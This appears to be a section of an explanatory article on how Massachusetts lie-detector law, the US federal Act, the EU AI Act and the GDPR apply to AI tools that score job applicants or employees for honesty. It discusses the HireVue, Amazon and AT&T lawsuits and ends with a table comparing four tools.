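The federal Act lets states pass stricter laws. Massachusetts's *Section 19B* defines a lie detector test as any test that uses a device, mechanism, instrument or "written examination" and purports to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or diagnose honesty. The test only has to purport to do this, so it meets the definition even if it doesn't work.

The Massachusetts law protects employees and applicants, who can't waive it by agreeing to a test. It covers both public and private employers, as the state's Appeals Court noted in *Saliba v. City of Worcester* (2017). Police may use lie detectors in criminal investigations where other law allows it. Every job application form must include a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $500 and recover three times any lost wages. Employers also risk a fine, and a manager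 who condones repeated violations can go to jail for up to 90 days.

### Two cases about HireVue interviews

Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS in 2021 and had to record a video interview using HireVue's software. According to his complaint, the questions included "What does integrity mean to you?", and a second company's AI analysed applicants' facial expressions, eye contact and voices. He also alleged that HireVue had advertised that it could help with "lie detection" and screen out "embellishers".

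In February 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss Baker's claim about the missing notice, the only part of his lawsuit that CVS had asked the judge to dismiss. The ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, did not decide whether the interview was a lie detector test, because CVS didn't contest that point at this stage. The judge rejected CVS's arguments that applicants had no right to sue over the notice and that its absence hadn't harmed Baker. The judge reasoned that the statute lets people sue over any violation of the subsection that contains the notice rule, and that a notice would have led Baker to view the interview more critically. HR Dive reported a tentative settlement that July, so the court never ruled on the software.

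The second case came closer to that question. Mozart Saint Cyr sued the bank JPMorgan Chase over another HireVue interview, and a federal judge dismissed his lie detector claim on 22 October 2025. According to the judge's reasoning, quoted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), Saint Cyr had shown at most that an employer could use HireVue to detect lies. He also needed facts suggesting that JPMorgan had used it for that purpose. Employers help choose the criteria that HireVue scores, so the bank could just as easily have used it to assess something lawful.

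The judge gave the example of an employer who gives applicants an IQ test to find deceitful people, believing that people with certain IQs are deceitful. That would probably break the law even if the belief is baseless. By the same logic, philosophybear's classifier would count as a lie detector test if an employer used it to catch lying applicants, even though it seems to detect liking. A test that could expose lies would be lawful if the employer used it only to measure something else, such as fluency in English.

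This rule follows the statute's wording, but applicants may struggle to meet it. An applicant sees the questions and the camera, but not what the employer asked the vendor to score. She usually has to sue to get the employer's internal documents, and under this ruling her lawsuit may fail because she doesn't have them yet. Saint Cyr appealed, and federal appeals judges appeared doubtful of his claim at a hearing in July 2026, according to Cullen (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*.

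### What if the employer admits to looking for dishonesty?

An employer's own statements can be evidence that a test is meant to detect lies. Justin Korn sued Amazon over a "workstyle assessment" that asked applicants to rate statements about matters such as planning, persistence and reliability, according to The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?*. Amazon warned applicants that it looked for suspicious responses, including attempts to "plagiarize, fabricate, or use outside assistance", and that these could affect their applications. On 18 February 2026, Judge William Young ruled that Korn had plausibly described a lie detector test, HR Dive reports.

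Two weeks earlier, a Massachusetts judge had dismissed a similar lawsuit against the telecoms company AT&T. That applicant had based the claim on an instruction to answer the assessment honestly (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*). The rulings are compatible because asking applicants to answer honestly is different from checking whether they did.

The Amazon ruling matters for text-only tools because the assessment apparently measured nothing about the applicant's face or voice. It may also matter for software that catches applicants using chatbots, because passing off a chatbot's answer as one's own deceives the employer, and the software arguably helps to detect that deception. The statute's wording is broad enough to raise the question of whether it bans plagiarism checks, though Massachusetts legislators probably didn't mean it to. Young decided only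 that the case could continue, not that Amazon had broken the law.

The Employer Handbook, a blog by an employment lawyer, advises employers to review what their tools measure and not to describe personality or workstyle tests as detecting dishonesty. An employer could follow the second piece of advice by changing how it describes a test without changing the test. Applicants would then know less about how the employer was judging them and have less evidence if they sued.

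The notice requirement is also hard to enforce by itself. After CVS settled, the law firm that represented Baker filed two new class actions against retailers over missing notices, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). But in November 2025, a state judge dismissed four such cases, against Nike, Walmart, Bloomingdale's and Warby Parker. None of the four companies used lie detectors, and the judge found that the missing notice had not appreciably harmed the applicants. An employment lawyer quoted by Murphy (2025), in *Judge*, fears that employers may now feel free to leave the notice out.

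Connecticut recently joined California, Colorado and New York City in requiring employers to disclose their use of AI, and Massachusetts may be next, according to Nutter's *The Latest in Labor, Employment + Benefits* (2026). Disclosure could help an applicant discover that software scored her interview, but she would still need to find out whether the employer used it to judge her honesty.

### The European ban on inferring emotions

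The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines that month which extend the ban to job applicants and limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, so employers can't use it to prevent theft or fraud.

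The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The article that contains the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission takes the limit from other parts of the Act, including the definition of an "emotion recognition system". Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers an employee's emotions from the way she types, but not software that infers them from the words she writes.

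It is less clear whether the ban covers lie detection from faces and voices. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. People can lie calmly, so a vendor could argue that its software infers an intention rather than an emotion. This argument is weak if the software looks for fear or nervousness as signs of lying, because it then infers an emotion even if it reports only an honesty score. The argument is stronger if a neural network classifies people as deceptive directly from video. The Commission favours a broad reading of "emotion", but its guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

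Philosophybear's method seems to detect something closer to an emotion than to a lie. On the Commission's reading, an employer could still use it without breaking the ban, because the ban is limited to biometric data and the method works from text.

### Polygraphs as high-risk systems

Tools outside the ban may still be "high-risk", a category that the Act permits but regulates. It includes AI that police, migration or border authorities use as "polygraphs or similar tools", if other EU or national law allows it. It also includes AI for selecting job applicants and for monitoring and evaluating employees, so it would cover most text classifiers that an employer used to judge honesty.

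Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable training data, declare how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell employees before using such a system on them. These rules address some of what went wrong with iBorderCtrl, whose developers never evaluated its error rate in the border pilots. But police and border authorities' systems are listed in a section of the EU's register that the public can't see, so a traveller might still learn little about the software that flagged her.

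None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses such as hiring, policing and border control, and the 2028 date is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The amendment didn't delay the ban on inferring emotions.

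### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to text as well as faces. A score for an employee's honesty is personal data, whether or not it is correct, and the employer needs a legal basis for producing it. Consent rarely provides one because employees and applicants have little choice. An employer can instead claim a legitimate interest, but must then show that the processing is necessary and that the employee's rights don't outweigh that interest. Necessity would be hard to show if an employer ran a classifier on an applicant's story about resigning when it could have checked the story with a phone call.

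The GDPR also restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same rule would probably apply to an employer who rejected nearly everyone with a low honesty score, even if a manager formally approved each rejection. It would not apply if the manager really weighed the score against other evidence.

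People are entitled to meaningful information about how an automated decision about them was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company can't satisfy this right by handing over only a complex formula. For a probe, the formula would be a list of perhaps 4,096 weights. The employer may not know how the applicant's words led to her score, but it would have to explain this in plain terms.

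In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights set out principles that are relevant to searching employees' emails. A company had dismissed an engineer after reading private messages he sent from a work account. The court found that Romanian judges had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the company had warned him that it might read the content of his messages, or whether it could have used less intrusive methods. An employer that secretly searched all its employees' emails for lies, without suspecting anyone in particular, would have trouble complying with these principles.

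### Four tools compared

The table applies these rules to a private employer with no special exemption.

| Tool | US federal law | Massachusetts | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | Banned | Banned | Hard to justify under the GDPR; if AI scores the test, the emotion ban may also apply (unsettled) |
| Video interview scored for honesty | Banned if it analyses voice stress; unsettled if it analyses only faces | Banned, but the applicant must show that honesty was what the employer wanted to test | Banned if it infers emotions from faces or voices; unsettled if it infers only dishonesty |
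| Classifier run on interview transcripts | Probably allowed (unsettled) | Probably banned if the employer uses it to detect lies (unsettled) | Outside the emotion ban; GDPR applies now, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Probe run over staff emails to find lies | Probably allowed (unsettled) | Unsettled | Outside the emotion ban; GDPR applies now and is a serious obstacle, high-risk duties from December 2027 |

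The entry for transcripts applies only if they contain just words. If they also record pauses, hesitations or changes in tone, the classifier would be using information about how the applicant spoke, which a European regulator could treat as biometric data.

The Massachusetts statute is hardest to apply when an employer runs employees' emails through a probe. The employer's purpose would be clear, and a probe could count as a "device, mechanism, instrument". But the statute forbids employers to "subject" people to a "test", and the applicants who sued CVS, JPMorgan and Amazon had all gone through something that the employer set them. An employee would first have to discover that her messages had been run through a probe, and then convince a court that her employer can test her without her doing anything.
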